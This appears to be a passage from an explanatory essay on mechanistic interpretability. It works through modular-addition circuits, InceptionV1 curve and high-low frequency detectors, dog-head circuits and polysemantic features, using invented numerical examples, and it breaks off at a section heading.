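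D fails the second test because it has a single quantity and no rule. It is a more accurate label than "blue bird", and it correctly predicts the response to a loose feather. But it can't be used to predict the effect of an edit or to build the unit. A readable version would have to specify what makes up the texture, perhaps fine parallel lines at a certain spacing together with blue.

### The regress objection

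Mechanism A explains a blue-bird detector in terms of a bird detector. A critic can object that "bird" is just another label, and that recognising a bird was the hard part. If the researcher then explains the bird detector in terms of head and wing detectors, the critic can repeat the objection for each of those.

An explanation can proceed one layer at a time, as long as it comes to an end. An image network has a fixed number of layers, and the first takes its input from pixels, whose values are given. The explanation therefore succeeds if it explains each layer in terms of pixel values or quantities that the researcher has already explained.

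The blue unit meets this condition at once. Its output could be the amount of blue light in a pixel minus the average of the red and green light, with negative results set to zero. This gives 1 for pure blue and 0 for white, grey, red or green. The bird unit needs a longer chain, with a rule for each link, for example from birds to heads, wings and feathers, then to curves and textures, then to edges, and finally to pixels. An explanation built upward from the pixels meets the condition at every step, while one that starts from the detector meets it only when it reaches the pixels.

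The chain can break at a polysemantic unit, or at a unit whose output depends on hundreds of small weights with no evident rule. Small errors also build up. If each of five rules reproduces 90% of the variation in its output, and these fractions multiply, the whole chain reproduces about 59%.

Explanations in other sciences also have to stop somewhere. Rabiza (2026) explains in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI) that they usually stop at components a discipline regards as fundamental or unproblematic. Pixel values, multiplication, addition and the ReLU are good stopping points for an image network, because anyone can state exactly what they are. "Bird" is a poor one, because it names the ability that needs explaining.

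An incomplete chain still has some value. The researcher can measure the bird unit's output for any picture, even if she can't explain how it arises, and then use A to predict the detector's output from it. She would learn that the detector does not respond to a sparrow beside a blue car, which she did not know from the label alone. But the objection does limit A to explaining how the network gets from "bird" to "blue bird".

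### A network that adds by rotation

One case outside vision comes close to passing every test. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised those pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through them it also became almost perfectly accurate on the rest. The label "adds modulo 113" was then correct, but it did not explain how the network calculated its answers.

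*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the method as turning points around a circle. On a 12-hour clock face, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees. Adding 9 and 5 means turning 270 degrees and then another 150. The total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the hand points to 2, the remainder when 14 is divided by 12.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the horizontal and vertical positions of the point on the circle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The first weights in the network turn the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The middle of the network, which consists of attention and a hidden layer of 512 units, then produces

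cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The last weights use these two values to give every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct remainder, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

With a single value of k, the correct answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong answers. For k = 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too large scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of k, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and the answer that is 8 too large gets about 1.4, because two of its other cosines are negative. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proves that a number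 of values proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the correct answer clearly from the rest, so the number needed grows slowly as the modulus increases.

Nanda and colleagues found these quantities in the weights and activations. The weights from the hidden layer to the answers consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five values of k. Subtracting these patterns leaves under 0.55% of the total size. The activations along the ten corresponding directions in the hidden layer follow cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), which account for 93% to 98% of their variation. The sum of the five scores accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs.

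They then tested the account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies (the values of k) from the outputs greatly increased the network's loss, a measure of its error, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%. They also removed the ten directions from the hidden layer, and the loss rose from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. This is strong evidence, because an incorrect account would be unlikely to predict so well which parts the network could lose.

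The account also gives a recipe for building a network without training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves this for a simpler design with one layer of ReLU units and no attention. Each hidden unit has a frequency w and two random angles, φ₁ and φ₂. Its weight is cos(wa + φ₁) from the first number a, cos(wb + φ₂) from the second number b, and cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂) to each answer c. As the number of hidden units grows, the probability that the network adds correctly tends to 1.

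The regress objection applies even in this case. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues described the hidden layer's inputs and outputs but did not explain how the layer turns one into the other. The identities require multiplying cosines, but a ReLU unit can only add weighted inputs and set negative totals to zero.

Yip and colleagues filled this gap for a related set of networks that add modulo 59. In these, attention always gives the two numbers equal weight, so the network averages their points on the circle. The average lies in the direction halfway between the two angles, and the hidden layer has to double that angle to get the sum. Each hidden unit contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. With many units, the total approaches an integral:

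∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs once around the circle. The half angle goes in on the left and the full angle comes out on the right. This explanation ends in weighted sums and a threshold, so it leaves no label to explain.

The same study defines the shortness requirement precisely. Checking the hidden layer by running every pair of numbers through it counts as no understanding, even if every answer is right. A good explanation lets someone put a limit on the layer's error from the weights alone, with far less calculation. Yip and colleagues obtained such limits, but they used a lenient standard, counting any error limit below 100% as evidence that the explanation had some validity.

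Unlike adding angles, averaging gives no direction when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their average falls at the centre. The score for the correct answer is proportional to |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so it shrinks as the numbers move apart on the circle. Researchers call averaging the "pizza" method and adding angles the "clock" method. Both fit the label "adds modulo P", much as A and B both fit "blue-bird detector". Testing pairs of numbers that are far apart on the circle should show which method is in use.

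In practice it has been hard to tell the clock method from the averaging method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows that a good fit is not enough. When artificial outputs from each method were fitted with the other method's formula, the wrong formula explained 81% of the variation both times. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined one trained network of each supposed type. In both, the inputs to the hidden layer formed the same flat disc, as averaging predicts, and the responses weakened as the two numbers moved apart. They argue that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. Everyone agrees that the networks use waves at a few frequencies, but nearly three years after the field's best-known success, researchers still disagreed about the middle step of the computation.

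This success was possible mainly because the task has a short exact definition. One formula gives the right answer for every pair, so the researchers knew in advance what any method had to compute, and mathematicians had long known identities that could compute it. The researchers could also check all 12,769 inputs. It helped too that the network was small and did only one thing, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge, though they add that the analysis still took a lot of manual work. The method may not transfer even to similar tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the transforms behind it as elegant but specific to modular addition.

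Multiplication modulo a prime shows that finding a readable method can depend on choosing the right quantities. Networks learn this task too, but their weights seemed to use every frequency, which suggested that they had no simple method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), earlier researchers had used a transform suited to addition. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. With the numbers sorted by exponent, the weights used only a few frequencies and the method became readable.

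A detector that looks unreadable may therefore have a simple mechanism that nobody has yet described in the right terms. But in this case the definition of multiplication led to the right terms, and nobody has a comparable definition of a bird. It is an open question whether natural categories have any short description.

### Sketches and full mechanisms

According to Rabiza's summary of work by philosophers of science, explaining a behaviour by its mechanism means describing the parts involved, what they do, and how they are organised to produce the behaviour. To find the mechanism, scientists break the behaviour into smaller functions and match each function to a part. They may then put the parts back together in a working model, which corresponds to the test of rebuilding.

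Craver requires such explanations to cover every relevant part and operation, without gaps or placeholders. Piccinini and Craver use the term "mechanism sketch" for an account that leaves out structural details. A is a sketch, because "bird" stands in for a computation that nobody has described. If the researcher replaced "bird" with rules that reach down to the pixels and showed which weights carry out each rule, she would have a full account of the network's computation.

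By Craver's standard this would still be a sketch, since it omits the computer that runs the network. Rabiza argues that such sketches are usually enough to explain AI systems, because the physical details seldom matter for judging or improving a network's method. That is reasonable for hardware. Any suitable chip gives practically the same output from the same weights, so describing the chip would not improve the researcher's predictions. The missing account of "bird" is more serious. Two bird units could agree on ordinary photographs but disagree on cartoons or on birds seen from below, and detectors that relied on them would then disagree too.

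Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, also defend the search for mechanisms, arguing that it allows people to anticipate how a system will behave in new situations and to change its behaviour by precise interventions. Methods that explain single answers, or highlight the important part of a picture, do not provide this kind of knowledge. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label shows where the mistake came from, but not why the word outweighed the fruit. Researchers who examined the network found units that respond to both images and written words, and Kästner and Crook argue that this made the mistake easy to explain and predict. The account is still partial, because it does not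 describe how the network computes those units.

On a rival view, a functional description can explain what a system does without describing its parts, as the rules of addition do for Marr's cash register. Similarly, the principle "it needs blue and a bird, but not in the same place" explains why B responds to a sparrow beside a blue car. Learning which of 5,000 weights carry the blue signal would add nothing to that explanation.

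Some neuroscientists go further and doubt that short accounts of mechanisms exist for brains or large networks. Lindsay reports that they would rather explain a network by its design, training goal and learning rule. For the blue-bird detector, they might say that training rewarded the network for separating bluebirds from other birds, and that colour helped. This could explain why the detector exists, but it would not show whether the detector works by A or D, since both would have earned the reward.

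Lindsay grants that a satisfying account of a trained network may not exist, but thinks it reasonable to expect some description shorter than a list of all the weights and activations. The rotation method confirms that expectation for one small network. Doubters are mainly concerned with systems that do far more complicated things, so this result does not refute them.

Whether a functional description is enough depends on what the researcher wants to do with it. The detector that adds blue and the one that subtracts its absence respond identically to every picture, so the difference doesn't matter for predicting responses to photographs, but it does for repairing the detector or finding out what will happen if training changes one of its inputs. A functional description can therefore explain a detector's responses, but on its own it cannot pass the test with edited weights. The researcher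 also has to know that the description is true. Descriptions A and B are equally clear, and only a well-chosen image or a look inside the network can show which is right.

In vision, the curve detectors of InceptionV1 meet most of the tests, and they lie only a few layers above the pixels.

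## The curve detector, whose method was read from its weights

In March 2020 a team at OpenAI began publishing the Circuits thread, a series of articles that mostly concern InceptionV1. The first was *Zoom In*, in which Olah and colleagues make three claims about neural networks in general:

1. Features are the basic units of a network, and people can study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
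3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls its three claims about neural networks speculative and compares them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

The second claim matters most for explaining a detector. If it holds, someone who knows what the units at both ends of a connection respond to can work out the network's method from the weights. *Visualizing Weights*, another article in the series, compares the weights to the compiled instructions of a program to be reverse engineered. Olah extends the comparison in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, where he likens units to a program's variables and weights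 to its code.

The ten curve units of layer 3b are the best-developed example. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each is most sensitive to a different orientation. The behavioural tests described earlier give good reason to call them curve detectors, but those tests measure only what the units respond to. The circuit work examines the weights to explain how the units produce those responses.

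### From edges to curves

The network builds its curve detectors over five layers. Units in the first layer detect edges, places where light meets dark at a certain angle. The next layers combine edges into lines, and then lines into small curves. Layer 3a, the fourth, contains early curve detectors, and layer 3b combines these with line detectors to produce the ten full curve detectors.

A curve detector has positive weights on simpler detectors placed along the curve. At each point, it gives more weight to those whose orientation matches the tangent, the straight line that touches the curve there and runs in the same direction. Much the same rule applies at each stage.

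The last step shows the rule most clearly. A 5 by 5 grid of weights links each early curve detector to each full one. When the two respond most strongly to the same orientation, Olah and colleagues found strong positive weights in the shape of the full detector's curve, surrounded by zero or slightly negative weights. The full detector therefore detects a small curve at every point along a larger one. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points. If an early detector is turned slightly away from the full one, its positive weights are often stronger at the end of the curve that it fits better.

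A unit could also be called a "curve detector" if it simply added up all the early curves of the right orientation, wherever they lay in its window. All 25 weights would then be positive, and the unit would respond to a patch of fish scales at least as strongly as to one long curve. The actual grids rule out this method, but photographs alone might not have.

An invented example with round numbers shows how the tangent rule works. Suppose a full detector looks for an arch, like the top of a wheel, and reads only three places in its window. It has a bias of −1 and takes input from four early detectors, each of which gives 1 for a small arch in its own orientation and 0 otherwise. The weights are:

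| Early detector | Left shoulder | Top | Right shoulder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small arch leaning left | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Small upright arch | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Small arch leaning right | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Small upside-down arch | −2 | −2 | −2 |

A large arch consists of a piece leaning left at its left shoulder, an upright piece at the top and a piece leaning right at its right shoulder. The detector gives 2 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 5. If something hides the right shoulder, it gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3.

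If the arch is turned 30 degrees clockwise about its top, and we assume that its ends stay in the same places on the grid, the left shoulder holds an upright piece and the top holds one leaning right. The piece at the right shoulder leans too far for any of the four early detectors to respond to it. The output falls to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A scribble that contains the original arch and an upside-down piece at each of the three places gives 6 − 6 − 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.

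In the real network, curve detectors in the third and fourth layers also respond weakly to curves turned 180 degrees from the ones they prefer. The ten units in 3b do not, probably because early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit them.

### Rotated copies

The weights of the ten detectors are roughly rotated copies of one another. Let W(θ, α, d) be the weight at place d in the window from an early detector of orientation α to a full detector of orientation θ. If R_φ(d) is the place that d moves to when the window turns by an angle φ about its centre, then

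W(θ + φ, α + φ, R_φ(d)) ≈ W(θ, α, d)

Turning both detectors and the grid by the same angle leaves the weights about the same. On a square grid, the match can be exact only for quarter turns, because other turns move positions off the grid. In the invented example, a quarter turn clockwise moves the weights for the top of the arch to the far right of the window and replaces each early detector with one turned by the same amount. This gives a detector for a curve shaped like a closing parenthesis.

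Olah and colleagues call a circuit with this property equivariant. A convolution forces a network to use the same weights at every position, but nothing in InceptionV1's design forces it to use the same weights at every angle, so this symmetry came from training. The symmetry is also evidence that the tangent rule is more than a chance pattern in one grid, which would be unlikely to reappear at the right angle in the others.

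Symmetry also shortens the explanation. The curve circuit has about 50,000 weights, the figure Olah gave 80,000 Hours for the largest circuit his team had understood carefully. Many of the edge, line and early curve detectors that feed the ten units also come in rotated families. A reader who understands one member of a family can derive the others, which reduces the material to explain by a factor of about 50. That still leaves around 1,000 numbers, but the tangent rule describes the pattern in the largest.

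### Arguments from the circuit

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the units detect curves. Four concern how the units respond to images, and the other three concern the circuit.

The weights of unit 3b:379 contain a method for detecting curves and no sign of a method for detecting anything else. Yet 45% of the unit's expected output came from images in which the labeller saw no suitable curve. If that output reflected an important second function, such as detecting fur, the unit should have strong weights from earlier units that respond to fur. Its strongest weights instead come from earlier units that detect lines and curves.

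But the detector also has many smaller weights whose role the team does not understand, and their combined effect could be large. Suppose a unit has 4,900 weights of size 0.01, half positive and half negative, and each multiplies an input of 0.5. If the positive and negative contributions are randomly mixed, they mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.35. If an image activates only the inputs with positive weights, the total is 12.25, more than twice what the arch gave in the example above. Weak weights can therefore support a rare second function that someone reading only the strong ones would miss. Olah and colleagues accept that their arguments do not fully rule out such a function.

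Another argument that these units detect curves comes from how later units use them. The next layer includes detectors of circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and Olah and colleagues report that these use the curve detectors as one would expect. A circle detector, for instance, should have positive weights for each curve detector on the matching side of the circle. This arrangement would be hard to explain if the curve units measured something else that often accompanies curves. It also shows that later units take input from the curve detectors, although only ablation could show how much the network's final answers depend on them.

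The remaining argument is that people who understood the method could build it themselves.

### Curve detectors written by hand

Olah's team built an artificial version of the circuit without training it. According to Olah's talk, they wrote a small Python program that set the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, ending in curve detectors. They worked from their understanding of the method and did not copy the trained weights. The program used the same sequence of edges, lines, early curves and full curves, with positive weights along the tangents and rotated copies at each stage.

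In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the artificial curve detectors with the natural ones by showing both the same drawn curves. They report that the artificial detectors approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Since the artificial circuit starts from pixels, the comparison tests all five layers together, and a serious mistake in the line or early curve detectors should have spoiled the final output.

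The rebuilt circuit shows that the tangent rule is sufficient to detect drawn curves, but another method might produce similar responses. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses the tangent rule comes from its weights. A person could misread those weights, but would then probably fail to build a working detector from them, so the rebuilt circuit is also evidence that the reading is correct.

Drawn curves are an easier test than photographs. The artificial detectors do not handle varied colours and textures as the natural ones do, so they reproduce only part of what InceptionV1 learned. A later list of open problems, *Image Model Interpretability*, includes the questions of how well someone could write curve detectors by hand, whether they could include colour, and how much of the performance they could recover.

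One way to find out would be to replace the ten natural detectors in InceptionV1 with the artificial ones and measure how many photographs the network still classifies correctly. Olah told 80,000 Hours that people can write the weights for part of a network by hand and splice that part into the network, which he called "a very high standard" of understanding. He was describing reverse-engineered parts in general, not the curve detectors.

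### Responses the tangent rule does not explain

Curve detectors respond a little more when short lines stick out at right angles from the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The team calls this "combing" and has several possible explanations for it:

- Many curves in photographs have such lines, for example the marks around a clock face or the spokes of a wheel.
- Combing might help the network detect fur.
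- Perpendicular lines might give more contrast with the curve than a plain background does.
- Combing might be a by-product of a convenient way to build the detectors.

Combing arises partly because some third-layer units that detect an edge with lines sticking out of it feed the later curve detectors. Nobody knows why training produced this arrangement. Combing also occurs in line detectors and in networks trained to recognise places, so clocks and wheels in InceptionV1's training photographs are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

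A more serious problem is that the tangent rule does not predict the large jumps in output, described earlier, that occur when a drawn curve barely changes. In the arch example, a small change in the early detectors' outputs produces only a small change in the full detector's output. The jumps may therefore begin in earlier layers, and the team found similar fragility in the second layer's edge detectors. A full account of the curve detectors would also have to explain those edge detectors, including their errors.

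The work was also slow, taking months when the team had expected to spend a week on the ten curve units. They say they understood the basics at first glance, and that the longer study led to new techniques for examining units in general. If the basics are enough, other detectors might take far less time, but first impressions can be wrong, as they were with the tilted-circle detector 4a:406.

### Curve detectors spread over several units

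The ten units cover orientations unevenly, with two wide gaps and some smaller ones between their preferred angles. The original team suggested that "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, help fill these gaps. The double curve units looked like possible cases of superposition, in which two curve features share one unit.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) tested this idea with sparse autoencoders. For layer 3b, Gorton trained one on the branch that uses 5-by-5 convolutions, where earlier work had found most of the curve detectors. The autoencoder had eight times as many features as the branch had units. Its training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Gorton chose positions with large activations more often, because most positions, such as those in plain backgrounds, produce small ones.

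Gorton tested the resulting features on drawn curves. Some closely matched the known curve units, while others responded to curves at orientations that no single curve unit covered. The original team had missed this second group because they examined one unit at a time, and these features are directions that combine several units.

The autoencoder split one double curve unit mainly into three features: a detector for each of its two curves and another double curve detector. Gorton suspected that the double curve feature was an autoencoder error, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many features. As the penalty increased, the strongest response of the double curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose. This supports the idea that the unit combines two separate features, though the evidence comes from only one unit. Gorton calls the work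 a very early report and presents examples without trying to show systematically how common they are.

Gorton identified these features from the images that excite them and did not trace the weights that build them. Given the symmetry of the known circuit, a curve detector whose preferred angle lies in a gap should have the same grids of weights as the other ten, rotated to that angle. A researcher could check this by adding up the grids of the units that make up the feature, each multiplied by that unit's share in it. If the sum were a rotated copy, the tangent rule would apply to detectors that nobody had seen when the team worked it out.

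### High-low frequency detectors

The high-low frequency detectors help to answer the objection that the team found a curve method because they knew roughly what one should look like. Neuroscientists had already found curve detectors in animals, and it is easy to guess that curves are made from lines, but Olah told 80,000 Hours that he had never heard anyone predict high-low frequency detectors.

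*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in layer 3a that each respond when one side of their window has a fine, busy pattern (high frequency) and the other side is smooth or blurred (low frequency). They respond, for example, to a photograph in which the feathers on a hummingbird's head are in focus and the background is not. They also respond to a music player's brushed metal next to its shiny screen, so the two sides need not belong to different objects.

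The label doesn't specify how such a unit gets its orientation. The unit could combine earlier units that detect a contrast in texture at a particular angle. Or it could read two measurements that have no direction, one of fine pattern and one of smoothness, in different places.

The weights support the second method. Most of the strongest inputs to the fifteen detectors come from the same two groups of earlier units, one responding to high frequencies and the other to low. To check the grouping, the researchers used matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of weights as the sum of a few simple patterns. They found two patterns, whose weights have opposite signs. Tests with drawn textures confirmed that one measures high frequency and the other low, mostly regardless of direction.

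For a detector with the busy side on the left, the method comes close to a single line:

y = ReLU(H_left − H_right + L_right − L_left + b)

where H and L are the amounts of high and low frequency on each side. With invented values and a bias of 0, the hummingbird might have H = 0.9 and L = 0.2 on the left and H = 0.1 and L = 0.8 on the right. The output is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. A hedge that is in focus all the way across has the same values on both sides and gives 0.

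The formula leaves some things out. One earlier unit detects a contrast in texture, yet it is weighted as another measure of high frequency, perhaps because the unit responds more strongly to busy patterns. The researchers also had to ignore the ReLUs between the layers they compared, which they admit is not a great approximation of the network's behavior.

The network uses these detectors mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Of the twenty units in layer 3b with the strongest overall connections to them, eight help to detect boundaries. Many of these respond about the same way whichever side of the boundary has more detail, which makes sense because the object can be on either side.

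The same detectors also provide some of the best evidence that similar circuits form in different networks. In 2020 Olah and colleagues called their evidence for this claim anecdotal, although they had seen curve detectors in four networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. It also applies the factorization to three networks other than InceptionV1 and finds the same two components each time, so the networks share a method as well as a type of unit. But most of these networks learned from the same collection of photographs, ImageNet, and the article reports only possible examples of the detectors in a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places.

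### How the curve circuit meets the five tests

The account of the curve detectors names its intermediate quantities (edges, lines and early curves at particular angles), states the rule that combines them, and is much shorter than a list of 50,000 weights. It therefore passes the first three tests for a readable principle, at least for the strong connections.

The tangent rule predicts how the detectors respond when a curve turns or when an angle becomes rounder, but it doesn't predict the sudden jumps. It also makes clear predictions about edits. In the arch example, setting the bottom row of weights to zero would raise the output for the scribble from 0 to 5, the same as for a clean arch. A similar edit to the real circuit should bring back the weak response to opposing curves. The edit Olah reported in his talk involved detectors of animal heads rather than curves.

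The hand-written version passes the last test for drawn curves, but not for the colours and textures of photographs. The account also answers the regress objection. It explains curves in terms of smaller curves and lines, those in terms of edges, and edges in terms of pixels, and no step depends on a label for something as hard to define as a bird.

Curve detectors are an unusually favourable case, partly because they are in the early layers, close to the pixels. Olah estimated that his team understood about 80% of the units in those layers, compared with roughly 30% in the whole network. Curves are also easy to draw, so the team could test thousands of combinations of angle and radius without finding them in photographs.

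Geometry also helps because it defines a curve exactly. On a circle with a radius of 60 pixels, the tangent turns by 30 degrees for every 31 pixels along the edge. The radius and orientation therefore determine which small line or curve to expect at each point, and the tangent rule does little more than turn this into weights. A rotated curve is still a curve, and photographs contain curves at every angle, so one explanation covers the whole family of curve detectors. Most animals in photographs, however, are upright, so rotated copies of an animal detector are less useful to a network trained on them, and a researcher who explained one such detector probably could not derive nine more from it.

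## What circuits show about detectors of dogs, cars and other objects

A dog facing left is a mirror image of a dog facing right, so mirrored pairs of animal detectors can be useful to a network even if rotated copies would be of little use. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that in the middle layers of InceptionV1, rotated families of units become less prominent and mirrored pairs become common. One such pair detects a person beside an animal, with the person on the left for one unit and on the right for the other. Earlier units that detect people excite each unit on its person side and inhibit it on the other, while other earlier units, mainly dog detectors, do the opposite.

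### Dog heads facing left and right

InceptionV1 has to tell apart about a hundred breeds of dog, and in training it developed many units that respond to parts of dogs. To check that one of them, 4b:409, detects more than snouts or fur, Olah used a feature visualization, which showed a snout, eyes and fur arranged more or less as a head. Geirhos and colleagues found that such images are poor evidence that a unit's label is right. The weights provide a separate check, because they show which parts a head detector takes as input and in what position each part activates it.

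In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues trace a circuit across four layers that ends in units which respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The circuit has two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads, which inhibit each other at every step. The final units respond to both. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases", and they were surprised that training could produce it. The network could instead have built units that responded to a jumble of eyes, fur and snout in any order.

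An invented example shows what the inhibition does. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing head and a right-facing head, and let

L = ReLU(l − r), R = ReLU(r − l), D = L + R

where D is the detector that responds to both. A dog facing left might give l = 0.9 and r = 0.2, so L is 0.7, R is 0 and D is 0.7. A dog facing right gives the same D through the other pathway. A heap of snouts and eyes in no particular order might give 0.6 for both, and D is then 0. A detector that simply added l and r would give 1.1 for the dog and 1.2 for the heap, so it would prefer the heap. Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two things is true.

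Inhibition this strong would also keep D from responding to a dog that looks straight at the camera, if the evidence for the two sides were equal. The inhibition in the real network may be weaker, or other connections may detect front views. Olah and colleagues mention, in an aside, that some parts of heads influence the later detectors without going through the left and right pathways. They do not estimate how much these connections contribute, so the mirrored pathways may be only part of the method.

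The grids of weights show where the parts have to be. Some units in the circuit detect a head together with a neck, and they respond to the head only on the correct side. Suppose such a unit detects an animal facing right. Its weights from the head detector, across five places from left to right, are −1, −1, 0, 2 and 2. It also has a weight of 1 for a neck in the middle and a bias of −1. With the neck present, a head at the far right gives 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, while a head at the far left gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which the unit outputs as 0.

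The last step also depends on position. Left-facing and right-facing heads excite the final unit in areas that extend from its centre in different directions, which lets the snouts meet at one point. A left-facing head lies to the right of its snout and a right-facing head lies to the left, so a unit centred on the snout has to respond to the two kinds of head on opposite sides. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance*, Olah and colleagues show the two grids of weights for this step, and one is roughly the other flipped.

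Research on monkeys and networks gives a similar explanation of how a unit comes to treat left and right alike. In one area of the macaque brain, cells that respond to faces respond similarly to left and right profiles, and so do units in the late layers of convolutional networks. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2024) showed networks three-dimensional objects from many angles. They found the same effect for several kinds of object with left-right symmetry, and for faces even in networks trained without pictures of faces. They attribute the effect to learning to distinguish symmetrical objects, which produces mirrored responses in the middle layers that later units pool over a wide area. This supports the general idea of two mirrored cases followed by a union. It does not require the two pathways to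 inhibit each other, so it does not support that part of the dog-head account.

The circuit explains how a detector can tolerate a change of pose and still depend on the arrangement of parts. It does not explain how the parts are detected. "Snout", "fur" and "eye" are labels for earlier units, and Olah and colleagues do not trace each of them back to the pixels as they did for curves. Fur might be the easiest to explain, since it is a texture, but a snout has no definition as exact as that of a circle. The regress objection therefore applies in full to the dog-head circuit, and the effort to write detectors by hand produced curve detectors but nothing close to a dog-head detector.

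### The promised test

*Zoom In* promised a later article analysing the dog-head circuit in depth and testing the theory by editing the weights. The series seems to have ended without it. Distill, the online journal that published the Circuits thread, lists nine articles in the thread, none devoted to dog heads or cars. The article on symmetry returns to the dog-head circuit only briefly, to show the flipped weights.

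Olah made one edit public, on a slide in his 2020 talk. His team removed the detector of right-facing heads with necks, and the network then misclassified animals that face right. The theory predicts this result, which also suggests that the more direct connections could not make up for the loss, at least for the animals the network got wrong. The result is informative because, in experiments that Barrett and colleagues reviewed, removing a selective unit often made little difference.

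However, the slide does not show how many right-facing animals the network misclassified, or whether it still recognised left-facing ones. The removal might have damaged the recognition of animals in general. A fuller test would remove each of the mirrored detectors in turn and show the network the same photographs in both orientations, flipped by computer. The network should then misclassify animals whose heads face the direction that the removed detector responds to. Cutting only the inhibitory weights between the pathways would test a different part of the theory, since the final unit should then respond more strongly to jumbled parts.

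### Cars stored in dog units

Layer 4c of InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars. According to *Zoom In*, it responds to windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom. Like the account of the dog-head circuit, this description specifies the parts and their positions. It also leads to predictions that the label "car detector" does not. For example, the unit should respond less to an upside-down car than to an upright one, and cutting its connections to the wheel detectors should weaken its response to whole cars more than its response to cars with hidden wheels.

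This car signal spreads over dog units in the next layer, which Olah and colleagues take as a sign that polysemantic units are in some sense deliberate. The network had already separated cars from dogs one layer earlier, so an inability to separate them does not explain why it then mixed them.

Spreading a feature across several units can seriously mislead a researcher who reads weights one at a time. Suppose the network spreads "car" equally over four dog units, so that a car produces an activation of 0.5 in each. A later unit has a weight of 0.5 from each of the four and a bias of −0.5. A car gives it 4 × 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.5, while a dog that activates only one of the four, at strength 1, gives it 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The later unit therefore detects cars, but the researcher would conclude that it detects dogs, because all of its inputs are labelled "dog".

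The problem grows quickly with the number of meanings. When an earlier unit u and a later unit v have five each, their one weight combines 25 possible connections. Roughly,

w(u, v) ≈ Σ_i Σ_j s_i(u) · V_ij · t_j(v)

where s_i(u) is how much of feature i the earlier unit carries, t_j(v) is how much of feature j the later unit carries, and V_ij is the strength of the connection from feature i to feature j. (This assumes that the features in the earlier layer point in nearly perpendicular directions.) The reader wants the 25 values of V and sees only their weighted sum.

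A weight of zero between two units can hide strong connections between the features they represent. Suppose unit u represents cars and dogs, and unit v represents trucks and cats, each at strength 0.5, so that each of the four connections contributes a quarter of its strength to the weight. If cars excite trucks with a strength of 4, dogs inhibit trucks with a strength of −4, and the other two connections are absent, the weight is 1 − 1 = 0, and the two units appear unrelated.

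A researcher can avoid this problem if she knows the directions in which the network stores its features. She can then calculate the connection between two features by combining many weights, as she could for the curve detectors that Gorton found spread over several units. In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped that someone would find a way to "unfold" a network into features that each have one meaning. Sparse autoencoders are the main attempt at this, and researchers have used them to look for circuits in vision transformers.

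### Features at every layer of a vision transformer

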